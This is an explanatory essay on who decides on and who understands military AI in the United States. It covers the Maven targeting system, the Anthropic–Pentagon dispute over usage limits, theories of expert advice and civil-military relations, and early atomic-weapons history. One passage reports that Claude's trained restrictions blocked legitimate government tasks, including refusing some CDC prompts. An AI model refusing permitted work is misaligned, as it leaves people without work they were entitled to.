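# Democratic accountability and expert advice in government decisions on AI companies and national security

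## Who decides on military AI in the United States, and who understands it

The United States armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and identify targets. By law, elected officials and their appointees decide how the forces use it. Most of the people who understand the systems work for the companies that build them or in the military commands that use them. Officials therefore rely on advice they can only partly check, from people with a stake in the decisions, and still have to answer to the public for what happens.

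Suppose a defence secretary has to decide whether a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, may help choose targets in the Maven Smart System. Maven is the main targeting software of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and runs on a platform from the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. An operator selects the box, compares nearby aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. With a language model added, analysts can also ask questions in plain English, and the model looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets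 in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026.

The secretary will want to know how often the system is wrong. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the Pentagon's approach, wrote in *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) that in 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. The software has improved a great deal since then, and those figures don't cover the language model. For a current error rate, she has to ask either Palantir and the language model's developer, which both earn money from the system, or the commands that use it. The commands have good reasons to want the system, because in exercises in 2023 and 2024 about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The users may also know the error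 rate less well than they used to. The reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them was eroding.

### Who holds which power

Democratic accountability means that people who hold public power must explain their decisions, and that voters, legislatures or courts can remove or overrule them. An official is not accountable in this sense if they work in secret or if nobody can remove or overrule them.

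The President commands the armed forces and can set policy on military AI without a vote in Congress. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directed agencies to adopt commercial AI models quickly, ordered a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action), and cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It bases public trust in the military on a chain of command and accountability running "from our democratic process" down to the troops, and it keeps commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. It ends with the standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. People who think the President's rules are bad must rely on Congress or the next election to change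 them, and a second-term President cannot run again.

Voters have only indirect control over who serves as defence secretary. The President appoints the secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at any time. The secretary has broad powers. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), required the Pentagon to adopt frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) within 30 days of their release. It also set up a board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute.

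That exception matters because it puts any testing rule that Congress writes into law outside the board's authority. Congress also approves funding and can call officials to explain their decisions. So far it has done more to speed up buying than to govern use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* describes how an amendment of fewer than 150 words in the defence act for 2016 let the Pentagon move successful prototypes straight into production under "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting rules. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. Congress receives a yearly list of them, but the public doesn't. The Brennan Center finds that Congress has done very little to govern use, though it does hold hearings. At one in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough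 to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The legislators best placed to check AI companies' claims also hear a good deal from those companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists tracked nine AI firms with a stake in Pentagon work. Between 2022 and 2024, the firms and their employees raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. The firms' spending on defence lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Traditional weapons makers spend far more, and these figures don't prove that money changed a vote.

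Courts can overrule the President and the secretary, but only on legal questions and only when someone with a legal claim sues. On security matters, judges also tend to defer to the executive where they think it is better placed to judge. The extent of this deference is unsettled. In August and September 2026, two federal courts applying different statutes reached opposite results on the Pentagon's exclusion of one AI supplier.

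Career officers and civil servants do most of the work of testing, buying and operating military AI. They answer to the secretary and to the law, and voters cannot remove them. The secretary's principal adviser on AI is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that officer is also responsible for accelerating adoption, so the person who tells the secretary whether a system is ready also has the job of getting systems into use. A division of the same office is supposed to oversee responsible use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined that division in October 2026. According to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, the GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten posts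 by February, that 29 of the Pentagon's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI remained incomplete in April, and that the working council on responsible AI had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

The shortage affects more than one office. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has halved the staff of its operational testing directorate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at several federal agencies said they had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

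Companies hold no public office. They answer to their owners, their customers and contract law, and sometimes to their staff. Google, for example, left Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. A company can refuse to sell, or attach conditions to a sale. Nobody votes on these contracts, and the public often cannot read them. *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that contract negotiations rather than legislatures are now settling the most consequential questions about how AI may be used. That seems a fair description of early 2026, given how little Congress has put into law.

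### What each side knows

Expertise is reliable knowledge of a particular question, beyond what an intelligent outsider could work out alone. It does not automatically extend to related questions. Military AI involves at least three separate questions: how a model behaves, what an operation needs, and what risks the public will accept.

A model's developer knows the most about how it behaves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on this knowledge in January 2026 while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a trial court ruling by the Northern District of California on the dispute that followed, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running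 operations. The distinction is sound, but Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it cannot see how the model performs on classified data in a targeting cell. Only the Pentagon can measure that performance, provided it has the staff to do so.

Military planners know what an operation needs. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. A company's laboratory tests would not reveal this, or how a ten-minute delay could affect an operation when a missile launcher is about to move.

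Nobody has special authority on what risks the public will accept. A developer may estimate how often a model will mistake a school for a barracks, and a military planner may estimate how many of their own troops will die without the model. Even together, these estimates don't determine whether the tradeoff is acceptable. That is the best reason to leave the decision to officials whom voters can remove.

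In practice both sides treat this last question as part of their own expertise. Anthropic based its case partly on what Claude could do reliably, but it also told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a moral claim. Hegseth, announcing faster purchasing in November 2025, said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is a choice about which dangers to run and who will bear them, though it sounds like engineering. Unlike Anthropic, Hegseth held an office with the authority to make such choices.

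Some questions need all three kinds of knowledge at once. One example, from an analysis by the think tank CEPA, is whether an AI system supports a decision or makes it. A targeting model may never fire a weapon but still shape the options a human chooses from. Whether that human is actually deciding depends on how reliable the model is, how many seconds the operation allows, and how much human judgment the public wants in decisions to kill. A developer can assess the model's reliability, and a military planner can estimate the time available.

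### How a supplier can limit use

A usage restriction is a supplier's rule, set in a contract or policy, on what a customer may do with its AI model. Such rules are ordinary in commerce. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An "any lawful use" clause instead lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Hegseth ordered that clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

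Classified networks are cut off from the supplier, so the supplier can enforce a contract term there only by legal means. The federal district court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Such a limit depends on the customer complying with it or on a breach coming to light.

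A developer can also train limits into the model before delivery. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the same dispute by the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. Such limits remain in the model wherever it runs, so a copy on a classified network will tend to refuse what it refused outside, even without a connection to the company or the customer's cooperation.

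They are also imprecise, because a model cannot verify who is asking or whether a strike is lawful, so it responds to how a request looks. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once. In one known case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov. Still, a commander has reason to worry about a refusal in the middle of an operation. The remedy is to test for refusals beforehand, which again depends on having testers.

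The last means is technical control over access and updates. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block some of them, suspend an account or quickly change the model. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. A company has very little of this control on a classified network. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. As Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model. The government at first argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access, but had backed away from that claim by August.

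A supplier can still decline to deliver the next version. That option has some value in a field where the lead changes every few months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, partly because that model might have fallen behind (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system in the field without federal knowledge and approval. This wording seems aimed at technical control, and it is less clear whether it also covers refusals that a developer trained into a model before delivery.

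### Why the question became urgent by 2026

For most of the twentieth century, the Pentagon either built its critical technologies or tightly controlled their production. But frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, developed large language models for a commercial market in which the military was a minor customer. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley.

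The models then moved quickly into classified work. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where it was the first frontier model. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By early 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was "extensively deployed" for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. When the two sides fell out over usage restrictions, the government found that its targeting software depended on a product it had not made and could not easily replace.

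On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the staff and facilities for evaluating what those companies supply did not grow to match. Michael said that by 10 September about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that all of the Maven work had moved months before. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either. Users can judge a model's speed and how much they like it from their screens, but it is much harder for them to see how often it picks out the wrong building.

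## How an official can judge expert advice she cannot check

A defence secretary who cannot check the advice she gets on a targeting model could let the people who understand the model decide for her. The idea is at least as old as Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it guardianship, meaning government by a small group that claims to know the public good and to have the virtue to pursue it. He examined it in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* and in a lecture drawn from the book, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), which he gave in Chile during military rule. He chose nuclear weapons because he thought the case for guardianship was strongest there. Few policies are as complex, and no other policy mistake could hurt as many people.

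### The case for guardians and the democratic reply

Elected leaders often neglect the technical choices that the law leaves to them. Dahl quotes the official who looked after the nuclear "football", the briefcase with the launch codes, from the Johnson to the Carter administration. According to the official, no new president in that period received more than one memo about its contents. Dahl uses the story to criticize the nuclear planners, but a defender of guardianship could use it too, because the one person with authority to start a nuclear war had barely studied how to do it, while specialists had spent careers on the subject.

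Dahl's main reply is that the hardest nuclear questions are moral ones, such as whether a country may risk a nuclear war to deter one, which targets it may strike, and when it should surrender. Designing warheads or planning strikes doesn't qualify anyone to answer these questions, and Dahl suspected that it might even dull a person's moral sense. He compares two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if it failed, almost everyone in the United States would die. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but if it failed, about a quarter of the population would die. Experts can estimate the chances, but their expertise can't settle which strategy is better.

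He also doubted that specialists understand the practical side as well as they think. They know one subject deeply, but policy draws on many, and their plans rest on hunches about how the world works. In the 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics with no special knowledge predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was proposing that both sides go back to single warheads.

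Experts may also have interests of their own. Dahl agreed with John Stuart Mill that people's interests are safe only when people can defend those interests themselves. Experts who rule without ever facing an election have little to stop them from confusing the public good with their own.

Some of this counts against elected officials as well. Dahl cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against a deadly flu. Most people switched their choice when the same outcomes were worded differently, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones. A defence secretary presumably would too. Democracy's advantage is then that voters can remove her for a bad choice and that the public can learn from its own mistakes. Dahl was also arguing against permanent rule by guardians, which he distinguished from authority that the people delegate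 and can take back. No American general or AI company is asking for permanent rule. Dahl offers less help with the practical question of how much to delegate and how to check the result.

### Facts from experts, values from officials

A common answer is to divide the work. Experts estimate how likely each outcome is, officials judge how good or bad it would be, and the two are combined to calculate the expected value of each option.

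Let p be the chance that a system fails, B the benefit if it works and L the loss if it fails. Fielding the system has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, and not fielding it has a value of zero, so fielding is worthwhile when p is below B/(B + L). As an invented example, suppose B is 1, the vendor estimates a 5% chance of failure and an independent tester estimates 15%.

| Loss if the system fails (L) | Highest acceptable chance of failure | Expected value at the vendor's 5% | Expected value at the tester's 15% |
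|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 4.8% | −0.05 | −2.15 |

If the loss L is 9, fielding the system is worthwhile on the vendor's figure but not on the tester's. If L is 4, it is worthwhile on both figures, and if L is 20, on neither. The dispute affects the decision only if L lies between about 5.7 and 19, so an official who has thought about how bad a failure would be may not need to know which expert is right.

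She can also work out the value of a further test. Suppose L is 9 and she finds the two experts equally credible. Her own estimate is then 10%, which leaves her indifferent between fielding the system and stopping. If a test could settle which expert is right, half the time she would field the system, for a gain of 0.50, and half the time she would stop, for a gain of zero. The test is therefore worth 0.25 on average, a quarter of the most the system could deliver. If L is 4, the test is worth nothing, because she would field the system whatever the result.

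The model treats not fielding the system as harmless, but human analysts also misidentify targets, so B and L have to measure the change from current practice. The model also assumes that the official cares only about averages. If she mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, she'll demand a lower chance of failure than the formula gives, and her preference can't be refuted mathematically.

### How values get into the numbers

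The division of labour works only if experts can supply p without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should want far more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

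One objection is that experts needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the official, as the vendor and the tester do in the example above. Rudner answered that someone who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5%. This isn't very convincing, because people can be about 70% sure of rain without first deciding that the evidence for "70%" is good enough.

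The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. Her reasons are practical and concern the form in which advisers have to communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions. If a Pentagon briefing had room only for "low", "medium" or "high" risk, whoever picked the word would be making part of the secretary's decision.

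Values can enter even earlier, when someone decides what to count. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a targeting model runs on 200 test images. It marks the wrong building in 30 of them, and the operator notices and corrects 20 of those errors. A vendor who counts only the 10 uncorrected errors reports a failure rate of 5%, while a tester who counts all 30 reports 15%. They agree on what happened in every image but disagree about whether an error that a human caught should count as a failure. The answer depends on how far one trusts tired operators to catch such errors in a real war.

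Rudner's remedy was for scientists to be precise about their value judgments. For an official, this means asking experts for the counts behind a percentage and their definition of failure, then choosing the definition herself. The experts still supply the facts, but she has to know more about how they produced them than a simple division of labour would require.

### Where experts and the public differ

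Hidden value judgments would matter less if experts had much the same values as everyone else. For the largest comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults in the second half of 2024.

| Share who say that | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
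| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| They are highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| They are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

In Pew's survey, AI experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public, but they worried as much about inaccuracy and bias, the risks closest to those of a targeting model. Both groups worried more that regulation would be too lax than too strict. The experts' views seem to vary with their employer, since 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39% of those at private companies. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and Pew warns that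 the results represent only those who replied. They also answered before the current models came out.

Many of these questions mix a forecast with a judgment about what is good. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked a question mostly about fairness, whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of 212 members of the public. Majorities of both groups were opposed. The sample is small, mostly European and far from random, as participants were recruited in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts and social media. Still, the gap is large, and AI practitioners stand to gain if such training is allowed.

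The experts did better on a purely factual question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts, 2037 among the public and 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). Leading models already finish many day-long software tasks, though with a success rate below 80%, so even the experts' date may be too late.

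An official thus has good reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI is improving. She has much less reason to adopt their view of which losses are tolerable. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining for workers, while the public also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income. In terms of the threshold example, the two groups may be working with different values of L. (These surveys concern AI in general; polls on company limits to military use ask about something narrower.)

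### Choosing between experts

Experts also disagree, as physicists did over the hydrogen bomb. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between them without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

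An official usually can't judge the technical steps in an argument, but she can watch how each side answers objections. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes that as some evidence that the first knows more. To use this on an AI developer, she could have an independent tester question its engineers in front of her. A military planner's case is often easier to follow, since it takes no training to see why a delay could let a target escape, but secrecy limits who is in the room to object. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out the more basic weakness that well-prepared debaters will outperform real experts who lack the same skill. This could favor AI companies, which can afford to hire good debaters.

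Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached it at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would approve a system 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. Her approval triples the odds that it is safe, so an official who started at 50% should move to 75%. If a second expert with the same accuracy runs a separate test and also approves, the official should move to 90%. If the second expert would have repeated the first one's verdict either way, the official should stay at 75%. Several AI companies may agree that their models are ready because they all rely on the same public benchmarks. Officers in one command may agree because the commander spoke first. Levy objects that outsiders can't easily tell when agreement is independent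 enough, since scientists constantly rely on each other's work and usually have good reason to. That is true of a whole science, but it's less of a problem for a single targeting system, because an official can ask whether the second team tested it on its own images.

Credentials have a similar limit, because experts award them to people who have learned the same methods. An engineer's publications are evidence that other researchers respect her work on building models, and a colonel's rank and staff training are evidence that he can plan operations. Neither gives the secretary much reason to think the adviser knows how well a human operator catches a language model's mistakes in combat, a subject too new to have many qualified people.

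To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly pay to study drugs they already expect to do well, but an official should still discount a developer's assurances about its own product. She should listen more closely when a developer warns that its model isn't reliable enough for some use, because the warning could cost it a sale (although it could also protect the company from blame or please its staff). A military planner earns nothing from the sale, but he wants more capability for his command and fewer deaths among his own troops. The public shares that second aim, but nobody involved in the planning represents the civilians who live near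 the target.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the prediction was right. Officials can set up the same kind of check by making experts write down predictions before a system enters service. If the vendor's 5% failure rate is correct and failures are independent, 15 or more failures in 100 uses would occur less than once in a thousand trials of that size. The secretary could understand that result without knowing anything about neural networks. She also shouldn't assume that expertise guarantees good forecasts. Dahl cites a review of many fields which found that experts predicted little or no better than laypeople.

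Both kinds of adviser are hard to judge by their track records. A developer replaces its models every few months, so an old model's record is weak evidence about the new one, though the record of the company's predictions still counts. A military planner may have years of operations to cite, but the armed forces largely assess their own strikes, and nobody may ever discover that a strike hit the wrong building.

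Levy concludes that Goldman's tests mostly help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the wrong sources will apply the tests badly, and applying them well takes some of the expertise the layperson lacks. This is a serious problem for a citizen reading about climate science at home, but an official can order tests, demand records and hire people to read them. She then has to trust those people, but she can choose people with no stake in the answer and track how often they are right. If she is as short of such staff as the Pentagon has been, she is not much better off than the citizen.

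### Officers, companies and the right to be wrong

How an official should decide whom to believe is a separate question from what an expert should do after an official rejects the advice. Scholars have studied the second question mainly for generals, and have given three influential answers.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain he called objective control. Civilians set policy and give officers autonomy in military affairs, while officers stay out of politics and serve whichever civilians hold legitimate power. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) describes this as the dominant model in the United States. But in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, the political scientist Peter Feaver and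 the historian Richard Kohn observe that civilians rarely behave this way and move the line between policy and operations whenever the political stakes change.

In Huntington's bargain, military officers get autonomy in their professional work in return for obeying civilian leaders. An AI company hasn't made that bargain. Its executives swear no oath to obey, and it may lobby Congress, fund candidates and sell to other customers. Giving it an officer's autonomy would grant it the privileges of a profession without the duties that justify them. Huntington's idea still applies to technical questions, since a secretary would be foolish to overrule engineers on what a model can reliably do, just as she would be on how far a missile can fly.

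Feaver's theory treats civilians as the principal and the military as their agent, like an employer and an employee who knows more about the job and may want different things. Civilians therefore monitor the military's work and punish disobedience. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that civilians habitually intruded into military matters during the Cold War, which counts against Huntington's claim that autonomy was the key to American success. Feaver also holds that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers should advise candidly and then carry out lawful orders, even bad ones, because the voters chose the civilians and can remove them. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), he calls this the main norm for democracies but concedes that it strains military professionalism.

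An official's right to make the final decision, even a wrong one, includes a right to hear more than one option. Feaver and Kohn warn that when generals offer a single "best military advice", civilians can take it as a threat that they will be blamed if they reject the advice and it leaks. In 2006 distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush both for and against sending more troops to Iraq, so he had to choose which of them to believe. A secretary with only one AI supplier does not have competing advice to choose from.

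A company is also an agent, but only on the terms it agreed to. The secretary can't court-martial its engineers, and her contract may not entitle her to see their test results. The company also has other principals, including its shareholders. Her right to be wrong means that the company's disapproval doesn't make her policy illegitimate, but that right doesn't oblige every company to help carry the policy out. An officer has accepted a duty to obey lawful orders, but a company that declines a contract has usually broken no duty. To get something like an officer's obedience from a company, the government has to pay for it, pass a law or find another supplier.

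Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, thought that good wartime leaders do more than choose among options. He studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their commanders constantly and often exasperated them, according to a Hoover Institution article. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak frankly and the civilian decides. "It's not about bullying or intimidation," he told an audience at Harvard, according to Martin (2002). His four leaders are all well remembered, and a fair test would include those who questioned their generals and lost. Cold War presidents who directed operations closely got inconsistent results, according to course notes from the National Defense University. The military may also resist being questioned. In a 2020 survey cited in the same notes, nearly 70% of veterans who served after the 11 September attacks agreed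 that civilians who have not been to war should not question those who have.

Of the three accounts, Cohen's gives a secretary the most to do when she faces a company, since it advises her to keep asking questions until the answers make sense. But it assumes that the other side has to answer. A general can lose his command for refusing to explain his plan, whereas a company can refuse by calling the information a trade secret. The secretary therefore needs to write her right to test results and error logs into the contract before she signs it.

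## Atomic weapons, 1945 to 1954: scientists, generals and elected leaders

Between 1945 and 1954, the US government owned the nuclear weapons laboratories and paid nearly everyone who understood the bomb, so officials making decisions about nuclear weapons didn't have to bargain for test results. They still had to judge advice they couldn't check themselves. Most of what their advisers told them is now public.

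### Using the bomb in 1945

Harry Truman became president in April 1945 knowing very little about the atomic bomb. He grasped the full scope of the work only on 25 April, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General Leslie Groves briefed him (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which was building the bomb, and he wrote in his paper for the meeting that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Only a few leaders in Congress knew about the project.

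In May Stimson set up the Interim Committee, eight civilian officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb and postwar atomic policy. Four of the project's leading physicists (Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi) served as the committee's scientific panel. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) reports that Groves later said the committee existed less to advise than to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

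Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Russia probably had uranium. A larger stockpile wouldn't make the country safe either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, which required trust, and a surprise attack on a city would destroy it. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

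The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought an international agreement was hopeless. It argued that the United States should then delay revealing the bomb in any way, because other countries would start racing in earnest once they knew that it worked. The report therefore advised against a surprise attack whether or not an agreement was possible. The scientists did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, and described themselves as citizens who knew of a danger that others didn't. They also wanted political leaders to weigh the decision, which "should not be left to military tacticians alone". An army censor changed the last words to "considerations, merely, of military tactics", so the sentence no longer questioned who should decide.

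Stimson's scientific panel disagreed with the Chicago group. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote on 16 June that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

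But the panel had just answered a political question. Physicists could say how bright the flash over a desert would be, but whether it would make Japan surrender depended on who held power in Tokyo and what they feared. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, knew much more about that than the physicists did. In the same week he urged Truman to make clear that Japan could keep its emperor. Grew wasn't on the Interim Committee; the State Department's member was its assistant secretary for economic affairs. Historians still disagree about whether Grew's approach would have worked. Burr cites Herbert Bix, who thinks Japan's leaders would probably have fought on anyway.

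A civilian did overrule the specialists on one point. The officers and scientists who chose targets had put Kyoto near the top of their list, partly because they thought people in an intellectual centre would better appreciate what the weapon meant. Stimson rejected the target because of the city's history and culture, a judgment that required no knowledge of physics, and Truman backed him.

The Interim Committee confirmed its advice on 21 June. Six days later one of its members, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, argued for giving Japan a warning. In July about 68 project scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking Truman to publish detailed surrender terms, but Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it. Only people who knew about the bomb could object, and their objections had to go up through the department that was preparing the attack.

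Historians also dispute how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between diplomacy and force, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision one not to override existing plans. Truman was accountable for the bombing in any case, and voters knew what he had done when he ran for election in 1948, but neither they nor most of their representatives had a say beforehand.

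### Who would control atomic energy

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they had much more success. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted a bill with the Interim Committee. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they wanted to ensure maximum security and lasting military control. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to support the resulting May–Johnson bill. It provided for a part-time commission, allowed serving officers to hold the commission's top jobs, and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy.

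A House committee planned one day of hearings on the bill and added a second after scientists protested. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi backed it at first, while many younger researchers formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and lobbied against it. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill with the scientists' help. According to the Nuclear Museum, McMahon first proposed to exclude the military from atomic energy altogether but had to compromise.

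The scientists knew from experience how secrecy rules could slow research, but they had no special knowledge of whether a general or a civilian should run the programme. On that question they lobbied like any other group of citizens, and Congress also heard their opponents before it voted.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Congress passed that July, moved the programme from the army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians appointed by the President. The commission owned the production plants and controlled the technical information, which Congress took out of the normal patent system. A military officer had to head the division for military applications, and a Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces. A General Advisory Committee of nine members advised on "scientific and technical matters". To oversee the commission, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic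 Energy, which lasted until 1977 and had to make "continuing studies" of the commission's work, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*.

The Act set no rules for using atomic weapons, and the decision to use them stayed with the President (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The commission asked its advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of a weapons laboratory, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the commissioners wanted to know what the weapon would be worth militarily and whether the nation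 would use it if it could be built. The second question was well outside the committee's legal remit.

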